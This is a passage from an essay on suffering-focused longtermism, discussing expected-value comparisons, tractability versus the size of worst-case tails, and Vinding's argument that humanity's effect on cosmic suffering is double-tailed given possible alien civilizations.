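His reply is correct, but the gap between two options' expected values can still be large. When both options could have the same astronomical effect, the ratio of their expected values is close to the ratio of their chances of having it. If those chances are 10 percent and one in a million, the expected values differ by a factor of about 100,000. The argument therefore requires a reason to give the weaker option a substantial chance, not merely a nonzero one.

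Baumann calls the idea a heuristic and qualifies it in several ways:

- The true effects of two interventions may differ enormously even if their expected effects don't.
- If an intervention is as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it, its expected effect may be close to zero, and a reliably helpful one can be many orders of magnitude better.
- We may be unsure whether a hypothesis is true but confident that our actions matter more if it is. For example, we would clearly have more influence in a multiverse with many copies of us than in a single universe.
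- He considers only uncertainty about facts, not about moral questions.

He also stresses that a tenfold difference is still large. Someone with ten years to improve the world could spend eight of them searching for an intervention ten times as good, and achieve twice as much in the remaining two as they would have in all ten without searching.

Baumann's arithmetic holds for someone who accepts expected value, but it would be the same if the 10 percent reflected chance rather than ignorance. Ignorance matters here mainly because research could widen the gap between the interventions again. For example, proof that the second intervention could never spare more than a thousand beings would restore the millionfold gap. The narrower gap is also no reason to expect less suffering overall, since it comes from raising the estimate for the weaker intervention without lowering the estimate for the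 stronger one.

### The difference an action makes

How options compare depends on how much suffering each would prevent, which may have little to do with how much suffering there is. To value an action, we take the suffering in each possible future without it, subtract the suffering with it, and average the differences, weighted by probability. Baumann makes this point in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, though he thinks the full calculation is often infeasible.

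Tractability, meaning how easily effort can reduce a problem, can outweigh the problem's size. Suppose the worst 1 percent of futures contribute 90 units of expected suffering and all the others contribute 10. Preventing 0.1 percent of the suffering in the worst futures would avert 0.09 units, while preventing 2 percent of the suffering in the others would avert 0.2, more than twice as much. Baumann suggests that some futures may contain so much suffering because suffering is hard to prevent in them.

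The larger the tail's share of suffering, the larger the difference in tractability needed to outweigh it. In this example, suffering in the milder futures has to be more than nine times as easy to reduce. If the worst 1 percent contributed 99.8 percent of the total, as in the five-factor lognormal, it would have to be about 500 times as easy.

The source of the tail matters for decisions because it affects what an action can change. If the universe might contain vast suffering in places we can never reach, that suffering is the same whatever we do, so it cancels out when we compare two actions. Uncertainty about the size of the region we can reach remains in the comparison, because our actions could matter more if that region is larger.

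The tail may come from events whose odds we can change, such as a war that a treaty could make less likely, or from fixed facts, such as whether computers are able to feel. No policy can change a fixed fact, but a ban on digital workers that might feel can still have a high expected value, since it would prevent their suffering if they do feel. Knowing the source of the tail helps us see which kinds of action are possible, but we weigh their expected effects in the same way.

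### When humanity's effect has two tails

Humanity could also reduce suffering. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Vinding argues that discussions of s-risks usually consider only how much suffering humanity might cause. If other civilizations also cause suffering on a vast scale, humanity might prevent some of it, so the distribution of our effect would have a tail in each direction.

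Vinding starts with a simple model in which N civilizations cause a total of S suffering. If we know nothing special about ours, we should expect it to cause S/N, but we can infer little about the range of possibilities from this average. He compares our civilization's effect on suffering to one person's effect on animals. A random person probably adds to animal suffering by eating meat, but some people reduce it through advocacy, and a few increase it greatly through cruelty. He expects the distribution of humanity's possible effects to lean toward causing suffering, by an amount that depends largely on whether we will have neighboring civilizations.

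This matters for whether reducing suffering favors human expansion. Vinding quotes an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that other civilizations will, on average, already have settled 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time we arrive. If we did not expand, other civilizations would eventually settle about 70 percent of the remaining 5 percent, and the other 30 percent would stay empty. Our expansion would add only 1.5 percent of the reachable universe to the settled area and replace other civilizations in 3.5 percent. If we caused as much suffering per unit of space as they did, we would increase the total slightly. If we caused less than 70 percent as much, we would reduce it.

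Finnveden's estimate depends on the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favors theories on which more observers exist. If we have no neighbors, the helpful tail mostly disappears, though Vinding mentions more speculative ways in which humanity might still prevent suffering elsewhere. Someone who accepts expected value can't dismiss the helpful tail just because we might have no neighbors, since a moderate credence in neighbors is enough for it to count. But if both tails were heavy enough, the expected difference would be undefined, as in Wilkinson's model.

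The two tails matter most for actions that change whether humanity expands at all. Preventing human extinction might allow us to displace a crueler civilization, but it also makes suffering caused by humans possible. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* raises the possibility that longtermists should work less on ensuring that humanity survives to settle space and more on making its civilization good if it does. Vinding tentatively reaches a similar conclusion. Better values and more cooperation would make humanity less likely to cause vast suffering and more likely to be better than any civilization it displaced.
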